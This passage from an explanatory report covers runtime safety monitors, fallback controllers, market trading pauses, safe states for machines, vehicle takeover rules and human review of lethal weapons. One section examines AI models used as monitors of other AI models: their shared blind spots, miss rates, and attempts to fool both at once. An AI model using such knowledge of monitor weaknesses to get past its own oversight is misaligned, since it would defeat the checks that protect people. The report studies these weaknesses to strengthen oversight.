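6. The fallback keeps control until the machine is well away from danger, and then the capable controller resumes.

The monitor checks each action before the machine takes it, because the switch to the fallback has to happen while the fallback can still recover the machine. The monitor approved the machine's current state one cycle earlier, so when it rejects the next action, the fallback starts from a state it can handle. If the monitor waited until the machine was in danger, the switch would often come too late.

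Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on a pendulum that a small neural network balanced upright. The monitor combined the pendulum's two angles and the speeds at which they change into one number, *xᵀPx*, where *x* is the list of these four measurements and *P* is a table of weights. Whenever the number is below 1, the fallback can recover the pendulum.

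Strictly, the monitor should compute this number for the predicted state, because one bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues used the current state instead because computing time was short and they had set the boundary well inside the true one. They saw no failures, but the shortcut works only because of that margin.

### A robot approaching a wall

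Suppose a robot drives straight toward a wall at 2 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s², and 0.05 seconds pass between a sensor reading and the start of braking. The robot covers 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 m during the delay and 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.0 m while braking, so it needs 1.1 m to stop. If a person has to notice the wall and press a button, which takes 1.5 seconds, the robot covers 3.0 m before it starts to brake and needs 4.0 m to stop.

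For a robot *d* metres from the wall, with speed *v*, delay *t* and braking *a*, the safety condition is

**d ≥ v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)**

| Speed | Stopping distance with the automatic delay | Stopping distance with the human delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.3 m | 1.75 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.1 m | 4.0 m |
| 3 m/s | 2.4 m | 6.75 m |

If the robot is moving at 2 m/s and detects an obstacle 3 m ahead, automatic braking stops it with 1.9 m to spare. If a person has to press the stop button instead, the brakes come on just as the robot hits the obstacle at full speed.

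The monitor has to act a little before the distance falls to 1.1 m, because the robot keeps moving between checks. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.05 seconds and the robot is 1.25 m from the wall. If the controller proposes to hold the speed at 2 m/s, the robot will be 1.15 m away at the next check, which is enough room to stop, so the monitor allows the action. If the controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the robot will be about 1.15 m away but moving at 2.1 m/s, and it will need 1.21 m to stop. The monitor blocks that action and brakes.

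At a constant 2 m/s, the monitor therefore brakes once the distance to the wall drops below 1.2 m. If the fallback took over at 1.0 m, the robot would hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s even with perfect braking.

### Setting the boundary for more complicated machines

The stopping formula covers one robot moving in a straight line. Engineers have more general methods for machines that steer, slip or fly.

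*Reachable-state analysis* computes every state the machine could get into from a given starting point, allowing for all disturbances within a stated range. Let R(t) be the set of states the machine could be in *t* seconds after the fallback takes over. The monitor allows an action only if, in the state it leads to,

**R(t) contains no unsafe state for any t from 0 to T, and R(T) lies inside S**

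where S is a set of states in which the fallback can keep the machine indefinitely. For the robot, S is standing still. If its braking could be anywhere between 1.6 and 2 m/s² and its delay could be as long as 0.1 seconds, the worst case needs 0.2 + 1.25 = 1.45 m, and that becomes the boundary.

If the real machine stays within the assumed ranges and the sensors measure its state correctly, this method guarantees that the fallback can keep the machine safe. A monitor that does the analysis while the machine runs must finish before the next action is due, which is difficult because these sets take a long time to compute. The computation also approximates each set by a shape that is slightly too large, and the excess can build up step by step until the monitor intervenes even when there is no danger.

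Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, did most of the computation for a delivery robot's safety checks in advance. This analysis took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. The robot then took 0.03 milliseconds on average, and at most 4.13 milliseconds, to check an action within its 50-millisecond control loop.

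A *control barrier function* is a formula, *h*, that is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the boundary. The monitor limits how quickly *h* may shrink:

**rate of change of h ≥ −α × h**

Engineers choose the constant α. Far from the boundary, *h* is large and the rule lets it fall quickly, but at the boundary the rule does not let it fall at all. If a proposed action *u₀* breaks the rule, the monitor replaces it with the closest action that obeys the rule, which is the *u* that minimises (u − u₀)².

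For the robot, leaving out the delay, *h* can be the distance that would remain after a full stop, d − v² ÷ (2 × a). With α set to 1 per second, the rule works out as follows at 2 m/s:

| Distance from the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² (brake gently) |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (brake fully) |

If the controller proposes braking at 1.5 m/s² when the robot is 2 m away, the monitor leaves the action unchanged. If the controller proposes holding the robot's speed at that distance, the monitor changes the action to braking at 1 m/s². A larger α would let the robot brake later.

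A barrier function guarantees that a machine will stay in safe states if it starts in one. The guarantee assumes that the model is accurate, the checks are frequent enough, and some available action always satisfies the rule. The robot meets the last condition because the rule never requires more than full braking. According to Jäger and colleagues, finding a suitable function for complicated machines with limited motors is still an open problem. Even so, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the method to the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet.

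A *shield* suits a learned policy, such as a neural network trained by trial and error, that picks each action from a list. Engineers describe the task as a finite number of states and work backwards from the bad ones:

1. Mark every state that breaks the safety rule as bad.
2. Mark a state as bad if every action available there could lead to a bad state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
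4. While the system runs, remove any action that could lead to a bad state.

For example, a robot on a grid might have two free squares between it and a wall. It is moving two squares per step and can change its speed by only one square per step. If it holds its speed, it will end this step on the last free square without touching the wall, but it will crash on the next step because it can't slow to less than one square. The shield therefore removes "hold speed" as an option now, while the robot can still stop in time.

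The guarantee holds no matter how badly the policy has learned, so a shield can also protect a robot during training. But it depends on the finite description including everything that can happen and on the sensors correctly identifying the robot's state. Machines with many moving parts can have too many states to list.

A shield restricts single actions but leaves the capable controller in charge, while Simplex switching takes control away from that controller. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest using a shield for minor violations and a switch for serious ones.

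### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance in service since 2014, in its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system contains no machine learning, and it monitors a human pilot in the role of the capable but unproven controller. DefenceTalk reports that between 1992 and 2004, F-16s had 34 accidents in which pilots flew controllable aircraft into the ground, killing 24 people.

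Auto GCAS uses the jet's position to build a profile of the highest ground ahead, and constantly computes the path the jet would follow if it started to recover now. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system starts the recovery when that path would hit the terrain. The jet rolls its wings level and pulls up, and the pilot gets control back at a safe altitude. In effect, this is reachable-state analysis with one carefully chosen recovery path.

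*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an instructor radioing another pilot to recover from a dive. The jet was still diving at his third call, when Auto GCAS took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor was on the loop, had noticed the problem and knew the right response, but he could not control the jet himself.

Before the system entered service, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were a fair sample of real emergencies, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560, with 95 percent confidence. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that the system had been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s by 2023. Those pilots would probably have died without it, but the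 count doesn't show how many jets crashed anyway or how often the system intervened needlessly.

Auto GCAS acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up, so a pilot who flies low on purpose will rarely trigger it, and can override it. Waiting leaves a smaller margin for errors in the position or the terrain map. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying aircraft with advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks themselves.

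### Experiments with learned controllers

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) ran 480 simulations of a delivery robot driven by neural networks. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path, because the sidewalk was about 2 m wide. They trained one network fully and stopped training another early so that it would drive badly. The fallback was a conventional steering rule with a top speed of 0.5 m/s.

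In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) injected a fault into a simulated car's AI driver. They recorded the AI's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car drove as if nothing were there. A monitor looked for obstacles with a conventional laser-based method and braked when the AI had missed one.

| Test | Without the check | With the check | Cost | Source |
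|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with the undertrained network, square route | Strayed up to 2.75 m | Strayed up to 0.94 m | Average speed fell from 0.81 to 0.50 m/s | Jäger and colleagues |
| Robot with the trained network, square route | Strayed up to 1.38 m | Strayed up to 0.71 m | Average speed fell from 0.73 to 0.49 m/s | Jäger and colleagues |
| Car with an obstacle in its lane | Crashed in all 10 runs | No crashes | The car stopped in every run and did not finish | Bansal and colleagues |
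| Car with an obstacle in the next lane | No crashes, and 10 of 10 runs finished | No crashes, but 1 of 10 runs finished | Nine runs ended in a needless stop | Bansal and colleagues |

The check worked in every test, but on the square route the robot would have done better without a neural network. The fallback by itself averaged 0.49 m/s there and never strayed more than 0.54 m, while the monitored networks were hardly any faster and strayed further. On a gently curving route, the monitored network was modestly faster, averaging 0.54 m/s compared with 0.50 for the fallback.

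The car finished fewer routes with the monitor partly because the experiment ended each run when the car stopped. In a separate simulation, the monitor passed the obstacle's location to the car's planner so that the planner could try to steer around it, and the car finished 29 of 39 routes.

Nesti and colleagues tested a physical rover in a corridor. As the rover neared an obstacle, the monitor capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and then stopped it. The stop didn't require human approval, but a person had to acknowledge it before the neural network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within a tenth of a second. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, and the speed caps kept the rover slow enough near the walls to finish the course.

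### How the check can fail

A safety system can cause harm when its sensor data is wrong. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, conventional flight software relied on a single sensor, which wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Engineers can have the software compare independent sensors and treat a missing or outdated reading as a reason to switch. They can also add the known error to the boundary. If the warehouse robot's laser might overestimate distances by 0.2 m, the robot needs 1.3 m instead of 1.1 m. These measures don't cover every case, and the safety proof by Bansal and colleagues assumes that the sensors work.

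An inaccurate model puts the boundary in the wrong place. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, the robot needs 2.1 m to stop. If the monitor still uses 1.1 m, the robot will hit the wall at 1.4 m/s.

Jäger and colleagues measured how badly a monitor can fail when its model of the robot is inaccurate. In 4,000 simulated runs, they reversed the robot's steering for three seconds while the monitor predicted one step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. The robot always stayed within the permitted 1 m, but the simulation used the same equations as the monitor, which left out wheel slip and motor delay. On the real robot, predicting one step ahead failed with every version of the fallback, and the robot once strayed 11.4 m.

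The researchers responded by looking further ahead. Ten steps appeared to be enough in a more realistic simulation, but the real robot still broke the limit in 3 of 129 interventions. With 15 steps, it stayed within 0.69 m in all 70. The researchers chose 15 by trial and didn't prove it was enough, and 70 successes show only that the failure rate is probably below about 4 percent. Building slip and delay into the model would be better than choosing the number by trial. With either method, engineers need to inject faults into the real machine before they trust the boundary.

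Small fluctuations near the boundary can switch control back and forth many times a second. This wears out motors and can make the machine unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, a stricter threshold for switching back. In the pendulum experiment, the fallback took over when the number reached 1, and the network resumed only when it fell below 0.1. Another remedy is a minimum time under the fallback. The 2025 delivery robot had to stay under the fallback for at least 12.45 seconds, which helps explain why it was so slow. The 2026 version returned control as soon as the robot was close enough to its path. On an urban test track, its fallback took over three times in three runs, for about a second at most.

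Needless switching is harder to fix, because changes that reduce it often make the monitor miss real danger. The 2026 robot used nearby points to estimate how sharply its path curved. Noise caused false alarms when it used too few points, but using many smoothed sharp turns out of the estimate. Giving the monitor more information can help when adjusting a threshold can't. When Bansal and colleagues added lane positions to the monitor's input, it eased off the throttle for obstacles in the next lane instead of braking hard, and 7 of 10 runs finished, up from 1. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) proposes using barrier functions to avoid needless recoveries in aircraft.

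A monitor doesn't protect against faults it shares with the controller. If both rely on the same camera, glare can hide a pedestrian from both. The rover's fallback and monitor therefore used only the laser and ran in a separate part of the computer, which had no internet access and which the neural network's software couldn't interfere with.

The lane information in the car experiment came from the AI, so it could have introduced a shared fault. Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor keeps its guarantee if the information it uses from the AI neither feeds into the function it is checking nor depends on that function. They argue that lane detection meets this condition when the monitor checks obstacle detection. But in their car a single neural network does both using the same sensors, so one cause could well make both fail together, a case the proof doesn't cover.

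Their formulas do show what borrowing costs when both fail. Suppose each fault has an even chance of spreading along every path open to it. The chance of an accident is then 50 percent with a monitor that ignores the AI's lanes, 62.5 percent with one that uses them, and 75 percent with no monitor. (The even chances are invented, but the order is the same for any values.)

Some harms can't be written as a boundary. Zheng and colleagues point out that a property may depend on something the sensors can't observe, on future behaviour, or on a calculation too slow to finish in time. A robot can measure its distance from a patient but not whether it is frightening her, and even a perfect collision monitor won't stop it from delivering the wrong medicine. Engineers can look for a measurable substitute, such as a lower speed near beds, or add a separate check of the label. If neither is good enough,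 there should be a person at a checkpoint, or the machine shouldn't do the task.

### Using a second AI model as the monitor

Formulas can check distances and forces, but not whether an email reveals a secret. For judgments like the second, an AI monitor may be the only automatic check. Claude Code's auto mode uses one, which had a miss rate of 11 percent in Anthropic's test. That rate would be unacceptable in a machine that could kill someone.

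Agreement between two AI models is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because both may make the same mistakes. Suppose one model, the controller, does something dangerous once in 10,000 actions, and a second model that monitors it misses 1 percent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, one action in a million is dangerous and gets through. If the monitor misses half of the controller's dangerous actions, perhaps because both models learned from similar data, that rises to one in 20,000. The monitor could still have a low miss rate in a test that used other kinds of mistakes.

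An organisation that wants to rely on an AI monitor should therefore have:

- test results on the controller's own failures, as well as on invented ones;
- enough dangerous cases to show a low miss rate (about 300 without a miss for a rate below 1 percent);
- the results of outsiders' attempts to fool both models with the same input;
- its slowest response time, since neural networks can be erratic (in the pendulum experiment, the round trip to the network and back took between 0.3 and 3.98 milliseconds, with only 4 available);
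- new results whenever either model changes.

Where a conventional check is possible, AI can make proposals that are used only if they pass it. Zheng and colleagues would let AI models propose monitoring rules, provided that an independent method verifies each rule before use. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) allows even the fallback controller to be unproven. The fallback produces a sequence of commands, and a checker confirms that the whole sequence leads to a state in which the machine will stay safe. If a new sequence fails the check, the machine carries out the last one that passed. The method kept simulated F-16s apart even though both of their controllers could make mistakes.

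If an AI monitor and a conventional monitor are both available, the AI monitor should be able to add restrictions but not lift the conventional monitor's. A mistake by the AI monitor can then cause a needless stop but can't cancel a necessary one.

### What people still decide

People choose the boundary that the monitor enforces. The delivery robot's limit was 1 m because of the sidewalk's width, and Nesti and colleagues made the rover's side zones small because larger ones would have kept stopping it in a 2 m corridor. Both choices are sensible for an experiment, but on a public sidewalk someone would have to decide whether a robot 1 m off its path leaves enough room for a wheelchair. The monitor would enforce that decision even if it was wrong.

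People also choose the fallback, based on which states the machine can safely stay in. Hard braking suits a warehouse robot but might cause a car on a motorway to be hit from behind. A jet can't stop, so it has to pull up.

Choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms also takes judgement. A monitor that checks 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 causes a false alarm, a robot that runs all day will stop needlessly about 17 times. Staff might tolerate that, or they might look for a way to switch the monitor off. Uber made this kind of judgement when it chose a one-second delay before emergency braking. Needless stops cost the operator money, but people near the machine can be hurt when it fails to stop, so the operator shouldn't set the rate alone.

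## Slowing, pausing and stopping the system

A collision monitor responds to one danger and then lets the robot continue. When the problem may lie in the system as a whole, people need to slow or stop it until they find the cause. A *permanent delay* holds back every action for a fixed time, even when nothing is wrong. An *automatic pause* halts the system when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. A person can also order a stop or take over the controls, which is called a handover.

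| Measure | Who sets it | What triggers it | How operation resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent delay | The designer or operator, before use | Every action | Each action goes ahead when its delay ends |
| Automatic pause | Whoever chooses the threshold, such as an exchange | A measurement that crosses the threshold | After a fixed time, or once certain conditions hold |
| Stop ordered by a person | Whoever gives people the authority and the means to stop the system | That person's judgement | Someone restarts the system, ideally after finding the cause |
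| Handover | The designer, within any legal rules | The machine reaches its limits, or the person takes control | The person gives control back |

Delays and automatic pauses work at any speed because they don't require a person to notice anything first. An ordered stop or a handover works only if a person responds in time. A handover is harder for that person, who has to run the process rather than just end it.

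### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known automatic pause, on May 6, 2010, lasted five seconds. US share prices were already falling that day when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and it trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

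The fund's selling program, which used no AI, aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began to sell them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

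Too few investors wanted to add to their holdings during the flash crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45, investors cutting their holdings sold about 80,000 E-Mini contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28 the CME's software detected that the next trades could set off a cascade of automatic sell orders, and it paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange carried out no trades. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and then rose.

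The pause didn't stop the fund's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before it. The program sold the remaining 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, faster than before, but prices recovered because buyers had come back. Few people could have read the market and decided to buy within five seconds, so other programs probably placed many of the new orders. People oversaw the pause only by choosing its trigger and length beforehand.

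It is hard to know how much the pause contributed to the rebound. In slides presented later that month, the SEC (2010) dated the rebound to the pause, but this was one event, and prices might have started rising at about that point anyway.

The pause also applied only to the futures. The sharp price moves triggered automatic pauses in many trading firms' own programs. Each firm had good reason to stop and check its data, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers for individual shares. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

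Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that uncoordinated slowdowns made this worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares when no other exchange did, so orders could go to exchanges that had even fewer buyers.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

US exchanges now follow the same rules for pausing trading in individual shares. Each share has a *price band* around its average price over the previous five minutes. StoneX, a broker, says the band extends 5 percent either way for large companies' shares and 10 percent for most others, and is wider for shares priced at $3 or less.

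If a large company's share has averaged $25, it can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price any seller will accept falls to $23.75, the share enters a *limit state*, in which it can trade at that price but no lower. The LULD Plan, which sets these rules, then gives the market 15 seconds to fill or cancel all the orders at the limit. This wait allows a brief slip to be distinguished from a lasting fall without anyone having to judge which it is. If some orders remain after 15 seconds, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it may extend by another five.

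Larger falls stop trading across the whole market. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) sets out the thresholds, which are based on the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The index fell by as much as 8.6 percent on 6 May 2010, so the present rules would have stopped trading. Falls of 7 percent stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

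Evidence on the benefits of price bands is mixed. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) compared the bands with the simpler single-share pauses that US exchanges had introduced in 2010. Trading pauses became less frequent for the larger, more liquid shares and more frequent for the rest. The number of trades that exchanges cancelled as clearly erroneous didn't fall. This comparison can't show how the market would do without any pauses.

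Pausing trading in some securities can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, exchanges declared 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so traders struggled to value funds while some of those shares weren't trading.

A threshold for halting trading can speed up the fall it is meant to stop, because traders hurry to sell before trading stops. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the scheme. Because the thresholds were so close together, anyone who still held shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the second.

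### Deliberate delays and batch auctions

Some markets slow every order. The US exchange IEX passes incoming orders through about 61 kilometres of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. During that delay, IEX updates the prices of certain waiting orders so that a faster trader can't exploit an outdated price.

In a *batch auction*, an exchange collects orders for a short interval and then carries them out together at a single price, so arriving first within the interval brings no advantage. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose holding these auctions at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. They found that price gaps between the E-Mini and a fund that tracks the same index typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each gap had hardly changed, although traders had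 spent heavily on speed to compete for it.

Both measures reduce the reward for being a millisecond faster, which is one of the pressures that lead people to remove pauses, but neither gives a person time to review anything.

A longer delay can give people time to intervene. For example, a company could hold its payment agent's first payment to any new bank account for 24 hours. This would slightly inconvenience new suppliers, but it would give the company a day to discover that a €48,000 payment is about to go to a fraudster, provided somebody checks the held payments.

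### Choosing a safe state

A *safe state* is a condition a system can enter and hold without causing harm. A circular saw is in a safe state when its blade is still. A robotic arm in a warehouse is harder to make safe. If its stop button locks the joints while the gripper is closed on a worker's wrist, the wrist stays trapped. A stop that opens the gripper would free her, but if the arm were holding a crate above someone, it would drop the crate on them. The arm may need to lower its load before letting go, which takes longer than locking the joints or opening the gripper immediately.

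An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and handing control to the pilot can also be dangerous. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) explains that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle the jet needs and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still watch the launch closely and remain responsible for the aircraft.

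Power plants disconnect to protect themselves, but they may do so when the grid most needs their power. In August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused faults on power lines. During one fault, solar plants stopped supplying about 1,200 MW. Many of their *inverters*, which convert solar power to alternating current, had registered a brief distortion as a dangerously low frequency. The remedy was to add a delay before they disconnect. These were conventional controls, like those in the Iberian blackout.

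| System | What an immediate stop can do | A safer state | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | It falls | Hover, then land | Until the battery runs low |
| Solar plant | The grid loses power during a disturbance | Stay connected through brief faults | As long as the equipment can tolerate the fault |
| Ventilator | The patient stops getting air | Simple, regular breaths and an alarm | Until staff or a spare machine arrives |
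| Insulin pump | Glucose rises, which can become dangerous within hours | A preset background dose | Hours, if the patient checks their glucose |

The last row applies only when the patient's glucose is normal or high. If it is already low, pausing the insulin is the right response. One machine can therefore need different safe states at different times.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi seriously injured a pedestrian by pulling over when it should have stayed where it was. A car with a human driver had hit her and thrown her into the path of the taxi, which used AI and was run by the company Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misjudged the type of collision and followed its rule for clearing the road, which is usually safer than blocking a lane. The taxi pulled over with the pedestrian underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

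To choose a safe state, an organisation can work through these steps:

1. List the tasks during which the system might have to stop.
2. For each task, consider a standstill, slow operation, holding the last position and a simple fallback controller.
3. Work out how long the system can stay in each state, and whether help would arrive before then.
4. Check that the system can still get there with a failed sensor, no network or little power.
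5. Ask what would happen if every system of the same type did it at once.
6. Decide who may let the system leave the safe state, and after what checks.

The fifth step is easy to forget. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. Each request was cautious and reasonable, but according to the company, so many taxis asked at once that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

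### What a car does when its driver doesn't respond

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) combines a handover to the driver with an automatic stop. It covers cars that steer and control their speed within a lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. The rules apply whether or not a car uses AI.

| Time after the request to take over | What the car does |
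|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual warning with sound or vibration, switches off any film on its screen, and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Strengthens the warning and adds vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins to stop by itself and turns on its hazard lights |
| Usually 3 seconds or more after that | May change lanes to reach a better stopping place |
| At a standstill | Switches the automated system off and leaves the hazard lights on |

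If a severe fault occurs, the car may begin to stop immediately. Otherwise it should brake at no more than about 4 m/s². At a steady 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres during the ten-second warning and another 163 metres while braking, a total of 524 metres. When the point where the system reaches its limit is predictable, as at a motorway exit, the warning must therefore begin more than half a kilometre before it, unless the car slows down during the warning. If an obstacle appears much closer than that, the car must brake or steer by itself.

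Even the slowest driver in the 2015 takeover experiment responded within ten seconds. No warning is long enough for a driver who has collapsed, so the car also monitors the driver. It checks for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it detects fewer than two, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 more seconds it prompts the driver to take over. If a driver loses consciousness, the car could therefore keep driving itself for about 55 seconds, or 2 kilometres at top speed, before it begins to stop.

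The car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be in its own lane. Because a car stopped in a fast lane is unsafe, a system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while stopping.

If a driver tries to switch the system off during an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay the switch-off until the danger of a collision has passed. Restarting is deliberately harder than stopping. The car can't move off without manual input, and the driver must restart the engine before using the automated system again.

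A taxi with nobody in the driver's seat can't rely on handing control to its passenger. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers must provide evidence that a system poses no unreasonable risk, have their safety management audited, and keep monitoring the cars in use. The rules exclude systems that only assist a driver.

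Countries voted on the same text under two agreements, which produced *UN Regulation No. 185* and *Global Technical Regulation No. 26*. Under the first agreement, a car that one country approves can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the second, which doesn't provide for countries to recognize each other's approvals. An official told AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they would take effect about a month after adoption. January is more plausible for UN Regulation No. 185, because countries normally have six months to object to a new regulation.

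In the new rules, a *mitigated risk condition* is the stopped or stable state that a car should reach after a failure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a gap that the engineering association SAE found in the draft's reporting duties before the vote. Manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach this state, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, and the draft didn't define an unsafe place. Under such a rule, a car that stopped on a railway crossing might count as a success. Officials were still refining guidance on the rules in September.

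### What went wrong with the Patriot missiles in 2003

A self-driving car can slow down when its predictions are uncertain, but a weapon's operator may believe that waiting will get people killed. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which used conventional automation, shot down two friendly aircraft, including the British Tornado mentioned earlier.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the battery's software classified the Tornado on 23 March as a missile that homes in on radar, because the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic query as a friendly aircraft would, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't easily check with anyone else. They fired in what they believed was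 self-defence.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. The inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the operators had taken for a ballistic missile. In a 2005 review of the system's performance, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that the batteries had faced nine missile attacks amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, or about 4,500 flights per attack. At that ratio, mistaking only one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile would produce as many false targets as real ones. The board found that operators had relied on a largely automatic system. It recommended giving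 them more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

### The proposal for a five-second minimum

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes that US law require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but sets no minimum time for it.

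Five seconds lies between her lower and upper limits. The lower limit comes from driving studies, in which people who had less than about three seconds could not build even minimal awareness of their situation, and understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. The upper limit comes from research on telling friends from enemies in combat, where position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made identification considerably worse.

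The minimum is meant for attacks on people and on platforms such as boats, when time isn't critical. Commanders could waive it when operationally necessary, and it wouldn't apply to defences against incoming munitions. Systems that protect tanks, for example, destroy approaching grenades within milliseconds, and others intercept mortar rounds seconds after radar detects them.

There is little evidence for a minimum of exactly five seconds. A driver who looks up at a road sees the hazard directly, while a weapons operator may have to judge a label that software has put on a distant object. The combat research concerned outdated information rather than time to think. Viteznik also gives the Patriot operator less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but the British inquiry gives the crew about a minute to decide, which is already twelve times the proposed minimum.

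The exemption for incoming munitions depends on correct identification, a weakness it shares with the exemption in Directive 3000.09. Both Patriot crews thought they were firing at missiles, so the exemption would have covered both mistakes. Viteznik claims only that a minimum time could make a correction possible, not that five seconds would have saved the Tornado.

Critics of requiring human approval argue that the delay causes forces to lose engagements. In an essay for the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2026) predict that people will become bottlenecks in fast, AI-driven warfare. Each late decision makes the next one more outdated, so opportunities pass and groups of autonomous weapons lose coordination. People under this pressure may approve decisions in bundles, defer to the AI or change its settings without permission. They conclude that weapons that decide without people are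 probably inevitable.

How much a five-second wait matters depends on the target. A boat at 40 knots moves about 100 metres in that time, but a missile at 300 metres per second travels 1.5 kilometres. This supports Viteznik's exemption and suggests that waiting matters little against many other targets. If a system tracks twenty boats at once, the waits can overlap, but a person can't divide their attention so easily. The bottleneck that Hill and Gerras fear therefore comes mainly from the review rather than the wait.

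A short wait doesn't ensure that people use their judgment, either. As noted earlier, some users of AI targeting systems spent 20 seconds on each target, which is four times the proposed minimum. One of them, quoted by Hill and Gerras, saw no value in the role except as "a stamp of approval". Kahn likewise argues that putting a person in front of a machine doesn't by itself reduce the risk, and can overload someone already under stress. She puts more weight on testing and on training users.

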